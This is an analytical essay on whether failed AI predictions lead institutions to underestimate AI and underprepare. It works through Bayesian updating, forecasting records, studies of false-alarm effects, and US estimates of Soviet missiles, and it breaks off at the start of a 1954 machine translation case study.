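# Overcorrection after AI hype: do failed predictions leave institutions unprepared?

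## The claim and how a case can test it

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s and has since gone through several rounds of high expectations followed by disappointment. Most writing about these rounds covers the expectations and the money that governments and investors spent on systems that did not work. Overcorrection is the opposite mistake. After a prediction about AI fails, a government, army or company may expect less of the technology than the evidence warrants, stop preparing for it, and be unready when it does work.

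People who follow AI policy disagree about which fault is more common today. Rosman (2026), who directs a machine-learning institute at Wits University in Johannesburg, writes in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* that governments are "dangerously underestimating" how fast AI could automate cognitive work. Scherer writes in *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* that officials of every party assume AI will transform the world, and that even those who complain about its effects are "critics, not skeptics". Both could be right, since an official may think AI revolutionary and still misjudge its speed, but their views would lead a government to adopt different policies.

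### Four links

The overcorrection claim is a chain of four links.

1. A prediction about AI fails.
2. An institution loses belief in the technology, and loses more of it than the failure justifies.
3. For that reason it cuts what it was doing, or declines to prepare.
4. The capability arrives while the institution is still unready.

If any link is missing, the claim fails for that case. An institution that never heard the prediction, or never believed it, has nothing to correct, and if the technology later surprises it, the cause is ignorance rather than overcorrection. Some loss of belief is also justified, because a failed prediction is evidence and should lower an estimate by an amount that can be calculated.

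People may also keep believing in AI after predictions about it fail. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, published by Tech Policy Press, an artist who works on AI glitches describes policy and legal discussions in which people apologise for sounding like sceptics before they raise doubts about AI. This is one person's experience, but it fits poorly with the idea that officials have stopped believing in AI.

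Or belief falls, at least in public talk, and nobody cuts anything. VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* cites a Deloitte survey in which 85% of organisations had raised their AI investment in 2025 and 91% planned to raise it again in 2026. The article uses the figures against people who dismiss AI as a bubble or as "slop". They also show that a good deal of dismissive talk can go along with growing budgets. (Buying AI products is not the same as preparing for what AI may do, so the survey leaves open whether these firms were ready.)

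Finally, the capability may never come, or may come after the institution has had time to rebuild, in which case the cut saved money.

The words "for that reason" make the claim causal. If an agency closes a programme the year after a prediction fails, the cause may be that parliament cut every agency's budget. Showing that the failed prediction led to the closure requires the agency's own stated reasons, or a comparison with similar programmes that had no such failure.

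### Terms

*Beyond the AI Hype* (2025), a survey of the evidence by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, found no shared meaning of "hype" in the literature or in interviews. Some scholars mean a mood of intense enthusiasm, others a collective state of anticipation, and others any claim about AI's performance that lacks rigorous support. The last definition is the most useful for testing cases, because one can check a claim against the evidence available when it was made. This definition covers alarming claims as well as promising ones. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) treats panic over rogue machines and utopian hype as counterparts that both misdirect public concern.

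An invented case helps to keep the terms apart. Suppose that a tax office is considering software that reads handwritten returns.

- Hype means public claims about a technology that run well ahead of the evidence for them. The vendor shows the software reading a hundred neat forms and announces that within three years it will read every return in the country.
- A failed prediction is a dated or clearly implied forecast of a capability that did not come true in time. Three years later the software still misreads one return in four.
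- Overcorrection means lowering an estimate after a failed prediction to below what the remaining evidence supports. The directors conclude that no machine will do the job in their lifetimes, although the error rate has halved since the first trial.
- Underestimation means giving a capability too low a probability, or too late a date, on the evidence available at the time. It needs no earlier disappointment: a tax office abroad that never met the vendor may put working software twenty years off because nobody there has read the trial results.
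- Underpreparation is a lack of the staff, money, rules or defences that a well-founded estimate would have justified. The office has dismissed the two people who tested such software, and has no rule about who answers for its mistakes.
- A capability surprise is a documented case of an AI system doing something that an institution or panel had put later or thought unlikely. In the sixth year a rival product reads 99 returns in 100, which the office's own planning paper had placed after the fifteenth.
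- An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI after disappointed expectations. Research councils in several countries stop paying for work on handwriting, and students choose other subjects.

Historians usually name the mid-1970s and the years after 1987 as AI winters, and dispute how deep and how general each one was.

### Capability and adoption

Capability is what a system can do. Adoption is how widely people use it, and an institution can be right about one and wrong about the other. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an influential essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is built on this distinction. It separates the invention of a method, the development of products from it, the decision by people and firms to use those products, and the slow spread through the economy as organisations rearrange their work. Each stage has its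 own speed limit. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan follows one example through the stages: large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text), then a code editor built on them, then individuals using the editor to make simple apps, and finally software fitted to each person.

The gap between stages can be wide. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reported in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after it first offered them. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. Narayanan and Kapoor also cited an American Medical Association finding that about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. An official who read only such numbers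 might well conclude that little was happening.

A forecast can also be right about the technology and wrong about its social effects. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a description of what AI would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter calls the technical part "eerily accurate" but says the part about social effects was wrong even in direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded the error. A ministry that rejected the whole forecast because of its social predictions would have lost good information about the technology.

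Institutions planning for unemployment need to estimate AI adoption, since a system that no employer uses displaces nobody. Defending against misuse requires an estimate of capability, because one competent attacker can do harm even if adoption is low. The Centre for Future Generations argues that much of AI's benefit and risk comes from the tasks it does well, since people tend to use it for those, rather than from the weaknesses sceptics like to cite, such as a model's inability to count the letters in "strawberry". Those weaknesses still cause harm when somebody deploys a system on tasks it does badly.

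AI capability varies with the kind of task. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report fast progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. A prediction that "AI will do research" by some date therefore can't be judged right or wrong until someone specifies which research.

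### Three positions

The most direct arguments that a backlash against AI hype is leaving institutions exposed came in August 2025, after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, warned that the launch would give officials a "false sense of security" and make preparation seem less urgent, though capabilities were still advancing fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, feared poor decisions in Washington and in companies for the same reason. *The biggest fallout from GPT-5's botched launch*, a post on an effective altruism forum, extended the worry beyond GPT-5. It predicted that more weak releases would follow, that each would feed the view that AI is "all hype", and that policymakers would "ping-pong between concern and complacency" without ever making a plan.

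Dan Kagan-Kans extended the argument from single releases to a settled view of AI in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026). He argues that someone who thinks a language model is only a souped-up autocomplete sees nothing to prepare for and just waits for the bubble to burst. The magazine N+1 predicted in autumn 2025 that AI's pace of improvement would stall. Within weeks, developers released three models that, according to Kagan-Kans, made AI capable of changing daily life.

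This is good evidence about writers but much weaker evidence about institutions. Kagan-Kans grants that left-of-centre politicians take AI more seriously than left-wing intellectuals do. Transformer quoted only one official, the White House adviser David Sacks, and expected others to follow. Rosman's more recent complaint is about governments, and it describes officials and firms as busy with privacy, ethical adoption and staff training while the larger change approaches. That would be underestimation, but not the result of a failed prediction.

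A second group holds that hype is still the more harmful error. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan brief for public service organisations, argues that sensational stories spread while nobody is sure what a new technology can do. Public bodies that fear missing out then buy too early, and are left with expensive tools that underperform or do not suit their purpose. Talk of distant futures also draws attention away from the errors that predictive software already makes in hiring, lending and child welfare. Coyne recommends that buyers first ask whether independent tests exist, whether they can run their own, whether a simpler change of procedure would be enough, and what happens if the tool fails.

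That advice is sound however capable AI is. Coyne's examples of failure, though, are mostly programs that score applicants or claimants. They are evidence against those products, but they give little support to the brief's wider judgement that AI in January 2026 was near the peak of a hype cycle, where the gap between its supposed and real abilities is greatest.

O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, argued that neglect results from scarce attention. Officials who use their political capital on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at virtually everything, have less left for privacy, civil rights and jobs. For instance, the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that year covered only models more powerful than any then in existence, so they did not address the reliability of models already on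 sale. O'Shaughnessy also doubted that more data and computing power would continue to bring gains. AI's progress since then has undercut that doubt, but the argument about attention does not depend on it. Scherer sees the neglected danger as financial, a speculative bubble that officials are helping to inflate when they should be resisting it.

Readers often place Narayanan and Kapoor in this camp, with some reason. In their 2025 essay, they expect AI's economic effects to take decades, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But they reject the label of sceptic. When interest in the essay rose after GPT-5, they said its new admirers had probably misunderstood it, because it predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning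 researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared AI to the industrial revolution and defended the framework as correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were calling for "serious reforms" of institutions, arguing that the speed of human and organisational change sets the pace.

That brings Narayanan and Kapoor close to a third view, that institutions are slow because of budgets, law and staffing, whatever they believe. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are plain, and disbelief in computers can hardly be the reason. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, draws on New York Times reporting to describe governments that responded to a flood of incidents involving AI agents mostly by "debating, drafting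 and waiting". Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks the alarm about AI is absurd but similarly complains that America's public-interest regulators "no longer function".

If slow procedure is why institutions are unprepared, many would have been just as unready had no prediction ever failed. Institutions end up unprepared under both this view and the overcorrection claim, so earlier events have to show which one fits a case. Slow procedure explains why an office never started preparing, but it does much less to explain why an office would close a working programme and give the failed prediction as its reason.

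### Choosing cases by hindsight

Few people write about funding cuts that turned out well, so the cases that come to mind are those in which the technology later worked. A collection of such cases will make scepticism look foolish however often it was right. Suppose funders drop twenty technologies after failed predictions, and four eventually succeed. A historian who studies only those four will find the funders wrong every time, though they were right about the other sixteen. The funders may still have chosen badly overall, since the loss from one missed technology could exceed the savings from all sixteen correct cuts, but judging that requires looking at the sixteen as well as the four.

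Predictions that failed and never later came true are easy to find. Kagan-Kans quotes the left-wing writer Matt Bruenig, who observes that before language models the technology industry was fixated for about a decade on blockchain and cryptocurrencies, which seem to have no productive use, and adds the metaverse as another joke that came to nothing. A company that declined to prepare for the metaverse lost nothing. Some warnings also failed. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor noted that AI manipulation of elections, which many had called imminent, had not happened. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, collects older warnings, including the claim after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war.

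Mueller's list has the reverse bias, since it gathers warnings that didn't come true. Some warnings don't come true because people acted on them. TechRadar's *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past* describes the year 2000 computer date problem, when banks and infrastructure operators prepared at length, midnight passed quietly, and the effort began to look laughable. Their work probably prevented much of the feared disruption.

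Hindsight also distorts single cases, because once a system works, the signs that pointed to it look obvious and everyone who missed them looks careless. A forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance did not make a mistake just because it happened, since such events should happen one time in ten. Decisions should be judged by the evidence that existed when they were made, including evidence that pointed the wrong way.

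### Four questions

We test the claim against eight episodes, from the American cuts to machine translation funding in 1966 to Washington's change of course on AI in 2026, and ask the same four questions about each. Eight episodes are too few to show how often the claim holds, and people remember several of them because the technology came back.

1. What did people predict, and did it fail? The answer needs a forecaster, a capability and a date, and it must keep forecasts of capability apart from forecasts of adoption.
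2. What did the institution cut or decline to do because of the failure? Stated reasons count for more than timing, and a shortage of money or staff is a rival explanation.
3. Did the capability then come sooner than the institution expected? If it did not, the scepticism was sound, at least up to the date of asking.
4. What did being unready cost? A capability can arrive early and do an unprepared institution no harm, for example because it can buy from others what it stopped building itself.

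## How far a failed prediction should lower an estimate

When a prediction about a technology fails, an institution may learn about the forecaster, the technology, or both. Each lesson needs a separate calculation, and an institution that combines them can easily count the same bad news twice.

### Discounting the source

In the invented tax office, before hearing from any vendor, staff put a 10% chance on software reading nearly all handwritten returns within ten years. A consultancy then announces that this will happen. How far the announcement should raise the staff's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often the consultancy makes such announcements about technologies that arrive, divided by how often it makes them about technologies that don't. If it makes them about 80% of the technologies that arrive and 20% of those that don't, the ratio is 4.

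Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and the rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9

Odds of 4 to 9 mean 4 chances in 13, or about 31%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 technologies like this one, 10 will arrive. The consultancy announces 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90, so 8 of its 26 announcements come true.

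Later the office discovers that the consultancy makes the same announcement about nearly every product it reviews, whether or not the product ever works. The ratio is then 1, so the office should lower its estimate from 31% back to the original 10%, but no further.

If the directors drop to 2% instead, they have overcorrected. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, and getting there from 1 to 9 requires a likelihood ratio of about 0.18. The directors are treating the announcement as evidence against the software, as though the consultancy were more than five times as likely to back a product that fails as one that succeeds. Its announcements would then be useful evidence of failure, but the office has learned only that they are uninformative.

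A single failed prediction is usually weak evidence that a consultancy's announcements are worthless. Even a consultancy with a ratio of 4 is wrong in 18 of its 26 announcements, or 69%, while worthless announcements fail 90% of the time in this example. Suppose the office thinks it equally likely that the consultancy's announcements are informative and that they are worthless. One failure lowers the chance that they are informative from 50% to 43%. Five failures, on five unrelated technologies, would lower it to 21%.

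This assumes that the office knows which part of its estimate came from the consultancy. If the staff arrived at their 10% after years of reading the consultancy's brochures, and the consultancy is then discredited, their estimate should fall below 10%. To show overcorrection in a real case, one needs some idea of what the institution believed, or had reason to believe, before the hype reached it, and institutions seldom write that down.

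### When a lower estimate changes a decision

A wrong estimate does no harm until somebody acts on it. The cost-loss rule, which researchers on weather warnings use a good deal, connects the two. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss if the event finds the institution unprepared, and p the probability of the event. If preparation prevents the whole loss, it is worth paying for when

p > C/L

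If preparing costs the tax office 1 million and being caught unprepared would cost it 20 million, the threshold probability for preparing is 1/20, or 5%.

| Estimate | Expected loss if unprepared (millions) | Cost of preparing (millions) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 6.2 | 1 | Prepare |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1 | Prepare |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1 | Prepare |
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 | Do nothing |

Lowering the estimate from 10% to 2% reverses the decision to prepare. If 10% was the right figure, the directors have saved 1 million and taken on an expected loss of 2 million. Lowering the estimate only to 6% would also be an overcorrection, but it would do no harm because the office would still prepare.

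The same retreat would be correct if the loss were only 5 million, because the threshold would then be 20%. The office should then have prepared while it trusted the consultancy and its estimate was 31%, and should stop once the estimate is back at 10%. In both cases an outsider would see a failed prediction followed by a cancelled programme, and would need to know the stakes to tell whether cancelling was a mistake. Preparation also doesn't always prevent the whole loss. If it prevented only half the loss in the original example, the threshold would double from 5% to 10%, which is exactly the office's own estimate, so preparing and not preparing would be equally good choices.

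With a threshold of 5%, the rule can justify preparing for events that fail to happen nineteen times in twenty. This makes an office's budget hard to defend, because an auditor will later find nineteen apparently wasted programmes for every useful one and may press for cuts that the rule does not support.

### Years in which nothing arrives

If people have worked on a technology for a decade without success, it is probably harder than they supposed, whatever the consultancy's reputation. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) sets out a way to calculate how far such a record should lower an estimate. The study, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

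The method adapts a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Davidson treats each year of serious effort as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. In the simplest version, someone who begins by giving each year a chance of 1/N should, after n failed years, give the next year a chance of

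1/(N + n)

The person in effect starts with N imaginary trials, one of them a success, and adds n real failures to the total. With N = 50, the yearly chance starts at 2%. Ten failed years lower it to 1/60, or 1.67%, and the chance of success within the following decade falls from about 17% to about 14.5%. It would take fifty failed years to halve the yearly chance, and two hundred to cut it to a fifth, as the tax office's directors did with their estimate.

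How much the estimate should fall depends on where it began. Someone who gave the first year a 50% chance has N = 2, and after ten failures should be at 1/12, about 8%. That is a sixfold drop, while the same evidence lowered the other estimate by only a sixth. Enthusiasts should therefore lower their estimates much more than people who were doubtful from the start, and a cautious ministry that copies the enthusiasts' cut will end up with an estimate that is too low.

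Davidson's full formula, 1/(N + n/v), adds a setting, v, for how firmly the person holds the first guess. Lowering v from 1 to 0.5 makes the estimate fall faster, to 1.43% instead of 1.67% in the example. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and finds that the choice affects the estimate much less than the first guess does.

Davidson's central starting estimate of the chance of AGI was 1 in 300 per year, counting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. The 64 years without AGI to 2020 lower that to 1 in 364, a fall of less than a fifth. Davidson concluded that the failure so far was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, and put the chance of AGI by then at about 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% defensible. Anyone who put it much below 5% must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

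Davidson lists the many things these figures leave out. The framework assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. It also ignores all evidence about how close researchers are and how fast they are moving, which some people would consider the most important evidence. An estimate made this way in 2021 ignored, by design, everything language models could already do. The rule is useful for working out how much a technology's failure to arrive should, by itself, lower an estimate, but it is a poor substitute for looking at the technology.

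The formula spreads the chance of success fairly evenly over time, so it also cannot represent the beliefs of someone who is nearly sure that a machine will come within three years and has no reason to expect it later. If the three years pass without it, that is strong evidence against the person's theory, and a small adjustment would not be enough.

Davidson also counts trials by researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years, and gets estimates for 2036 two to four times higher because both were growing quickly. When funding falls, these methods count fewer trials per year. If a government closes its laboratories and then points to ten years without progress, few trials have taken place, and the government has partly caused the lack of progress. Evidence from an AI winter is therefore weak, unless other laboratories were still trying.

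### When a larger cut is right

Sometimes a failure shows why a method didn't work, and the estimate may then have to fall a long way. Suppose the tax office's 10% consisted of 8 percentage points for software built on rules that programmers wrote about the shapes of letters, and 2 points for all other methods combined. If the trials show that no set of rules can handle the variety of real handwriting, removing those 8 points leaves about 2%. This is the figure the directors reached before, and the evidence now justifies it.

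In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed to such an obstacle in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation that attacked the AI methods of the day. Many AI researchers dismissed it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, another study for Open Philanthropy, reread the report expecting to side with them, but found Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Researchers had rarely replied to the criticisms, and often misdescribed them when they did. Muehlhauser admits that he had fifty years of hindsight, and that a reader in 1965 might have doubted that a philosopher could be right where prominent computer scientists were wrong.

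Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when, as Muehlhauser points out, his argument applied only to a computer programmed in the style of the time. An obstacle to one method should lower an estimate only by the probability that rested on that method. In a 1961 panel discussion, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought existing computers were badly suited to recognising patterns and translating languages, and suggested that such problems might need a different kind of machine, one in which no single component does an easily described job. Someone who accepted that view had good reason both to give up on the programs of 1961 and to keep a small sum for research on the alternatives.

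It is also easier to predict when some obstacles will be removed than others. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, separate "grind", progress that comes from work and money, from insight. People estimate grind fairly well, but nobody knows how to predict when someone will have a new idea. If a system fails because computers are too slow, a forecaster can track the price of computing and set a later date. If it fails because it needs a new idea, the forecaster should lower the probability for the near future and be much more uncertain about everything after it.

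### What reviews of old AI forecasts found

Muehlhauser traced the best-known early AI predictions to their original sources and found that the field's long record of failed forecasts, often cited as a reason to discount AI forecasts, is real but exaggerated. The hype peaked from 1956 to 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrongly predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1962 the statistician I. J. Good wrongly guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978.

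Other failed predictions look different in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. The line is often quoted, but it comes from a passage arguing that people would keep their advantage in many kinds of job. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article's errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", make his denial believable.

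The typical expert also expected slower progress than the famous ones did. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. An official who concluded in 1992 that the experts had been wrong would have been correct for only about a quarter of those surveyed.

After about 1973, according to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The collection of forecasts he used includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. This caution was sound while it lasted, rather than an overcorrection, because human-level AI did not arrive in those years. Researchers who stop publishing dates also haven't necessarily changed their minds, since they may only want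 to avoid the embarrassment of being wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala searched a database of 257 predictions about AI and found 95 that gave a date for human-level machines. They classed 62 of these as expert predictions, and 21 of those (34%) put the arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 33 non-expert predictions followed much the same pattern, and so did the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that current predictions probably shared the faults of the old ones.

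Part of that conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. They accepted the correction, and when Armstrong recalculated with proper groups, differences appeared. Among AI researchers, 27% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% among people working specifically on AGI and 47% among futurists. Half the predictions from everyone else were more than 75 years ahead. The samples are small, but an institution that asked only AGI researchers would have heard earlier dates than one that also asked other groups.

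The resemblance to failed predictions remains after the correction, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of it whose date has passed must have failed, however good the grounds for it. The record would therefore consist entirely of failures whether success were a year away or impossible. The record does provide information about how forecasters work, from which Armstrong and Sotala draw the moderate conclusion that people should be much less certain about any date. Greater uncertainty means taking both earlier and later dates more seriously, so it does not support a confident "not in our lifetimes".

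Nor is it easy to do better by studying other fields. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts that reached ten years or more ahead and found little of value, because many were too vague to score and the facts needed to check the precise ones were often hard to find. (Modern forecasting tournaments avoid this by fixing the question and the date in advance.)

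People also discount AI warnings because of false alarms that had nothing to do with AI. Scott Alexander criticized this habit in a 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay about an online thread that used past fears of coffee to suggest that fear of AI was just as silly. He considered several charitable readings of the argument. If it means only that warnings can be wrong, it is valid but trivial, since hardly anyone claims to be certain. If it means that panics are usually baseless, it needs evidence that baseless panics outnumber ignored dangers such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and nobody has counted them. If the coffee example is meant as data, it provides almost no evidence, because it is a single case that somebody went looking for.

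Alexander applied the same test to an argument on the other side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can wrongly call something impossible, but it is equally weak evidence about AI.

Alexander's criticism applies to unrelated alarms. It is much weaker when the same company has promised the same product five times without delivering it, because one source's repeated failures about one technology are evidence about the next promise. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much those failures should lower the estimate.

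### How people respond to false alarms

Most of the evidence on whether people lower their estimates by the right amount comes from warnings about physical danger. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who made an early study of the "cry wolf" effect, threatened subjects with electric shocks. In one design, subjects received three successive warnings before a shock was due and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz wanted to find out whether false alarms affect fear and protective behaviour separately. Institutions, too, can stop believing a prediction without cutting their preparations for it.

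Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used that variation in a statistical model of casualties from 1986 to 2004. It found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect was about as large as the effect of warning time, so forecasters could not expect to save lives by catching more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms.

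Casualty figures don't show what people were thinking, and surveys that ask them directly produce different results. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) analysed four surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with the warning records of their counties. On average, respondents thought 39% of warnings were false alarms. The actual figure was about 87%, and people's estimates had almost no correlation with their county's false-alarm ratio. That ratio also did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action, though those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude. 58% said they would be more inclined to listen to the next warning, although 44% said they would also be more critical of it.

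The surveys also conflict with one another. Lim and colleagues discuss an earlier survey by Trainor and colleagues, who questioned 804 residents of counties with recent tornado warnings. Like the Lim surveys, it found no link between the actual false alarm ratio and what people believed it to be, but people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Some of the disagreement may come from self-reports, since people remember themselves as more cautious than they were. The Lim surveys also covered one region where nearly every county had a very high ratio, so there was little variation with which to detect an effect. The casualty study is better evidence about deaths, but it can't establish that disbelief was the cause.

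An experiment avoids some of these problems. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants played the manager of a road-maintenance company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so under the cost-loss rule, salting had the lower expected cost whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 20%. A computer aid advised the participants, and the researchers varied how cautious its advice was.

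At exactly the right threshold, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms. A more cautious setting raised this to 38 of 56 (68%). PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that those nine extra false alarms led participants to trust the forecasts less, follow the advice less often and make worse decisions, although the effect was moderate.

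LeClerc and Joslyn found that reducing false alarms by making the aid slightly less cautious brought no significant improvement. At the lowest rate of false alarms, people again made poor decisions because the aid now missed too many freezes. But stating the probability of freezing alongside the advice improved both compliance and decisions, perhaps because a 25% forecast does not look wrong after a warm night.

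The closest evidence of overcorrection comes from an earlier version of the task. People who saw a run of inaccurate forecasts first later rated an accurate run 2.36 out of 5 for trustworthiness, while people who saw the accurate run first rated it 2.86. Some of that distrust was reasonable, because nobody had told them that the forecasts had improved. The participants were also students playing for small prizes over a simulated winter, so the result may not carry over to a ministry, which has analysts and files to correct its impressions but also rivals and auditors who will remember its last mistake.

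### US estimates of Soviet missiles

American forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces are a rare case of a government forecasting the same quantity for decades after a famous failure. In the late 1950s US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) within a few years, and politicians campaigned on the "missile gap". Satellite photographs then showed hardly any. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers from the 50 to 100 they had given three months earlier to between 10 and 25.

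For years afterwards the forecasts were too low. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, taken from the statements of US defence secretaries, with the numbers the Soviet Union later deployed. Each forecast had a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the actual number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high figure reached it only nine times.

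If the forecasts were unbiased, the midpoint should have been too high in about half the cases, so two in 51 is far too few to explain by ordinary bad luck. But the 51 forecasts were not independent. Several covered the same missile force in neighbouring years, and one wrong assumption about Soviet plans would have made all of those wrong.

The order of events fits overcorrection well, since the same government made an embarrassing overestimate and then a long run of underestimates. It is harder to show that the embarrassment caused the underestimates. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the period, believed that Soviet leaders had given up competing in numbers and said so publicly in 1965. Officials could have reached that view even if there had been no missile gap scare. Soviet policy may also have changed when Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, in which case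 a low forecast from 1963 was a fair reading of plans that Soviet leaders later dropped. But an error of that kind should have shrunk as new silos appeared in the photographs. Because the forecasts stayed low for so long, fear of a second missile gap is a plausible part of the explanation. The underestimates did not leave the United States defenceless, because it had a thousand Minuteman missiles by the late 1960s.

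Wohlstetter's critics denied that the pattern existed. One of them replied in The New York Review of Books that the previous twenty years showed "quite the reverse". Intelligence estimates gave a probable case and a worst case, and the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the worst case. The critic blamed pessimistic officials who treated the worst case as the likely one and asked for weapons to match.

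The two sides were partly counting different things. A twenty-year period includes the missile gap, the largest overestimate, which a count beginning after 1961 leaves out. The "threat" also covers more than the number of launchers. On launcher numbers in the 1960s, Wohlstetter has the stronger argument, since the actual figure exceeded the high estimate in 42 of 51 cases. The critic's point about how officials used the estimates does not depend on that count.

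Then the forecasts rose again. In 1976, after complaints like Wohlstetter's, the director of the CIA let a panel of outside hawks, known as Team B, reassess the evidence, and it accused the agency of playing down Soviet ambitions. By then the dispute had moved from missiles to warheads, because both countries could put several warheads on one missile. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a study of the Soviet build-up, reports that the American ICBM force carried about 2,200 warheads in the mid-1970s, and that the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year to its own. It also reports that some intelligence projections had the Soviet force reaching 14,000 by the mid-1980s. A decade at 500 a year would have added 5,000, so those projections assumed a much faster pace, and the Soviet force never came close to them.

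The 14,000 figure was the top of a range, so it is weaker evidence of bias than Wohlstetter's midpoints. But if blame for the missile gap helped push the estimates down in the 1960s, blame for those low estimates probably helped push them up again in the 1970s. An institution under that kind of pressure moves away from whatever mistake it was last blamed for, so it can become too credulous as well as too sceptical.

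## Machine translation after the ALPAC report of 1966

The first of the eight cases includes a dated forecast, an official inquiry and a steep fall in funding, all in the United States between 1954 and 1975. It is unusually easy to judge because the inquiry published its evidence and other countries kept researching machine translation.

### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty sentences onto cards, and the machine printed a translation every six or seven seconds. According to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004), most of the sentences were about organic chemistry ("Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes"), and about twenty were about law, politics and other subjects.

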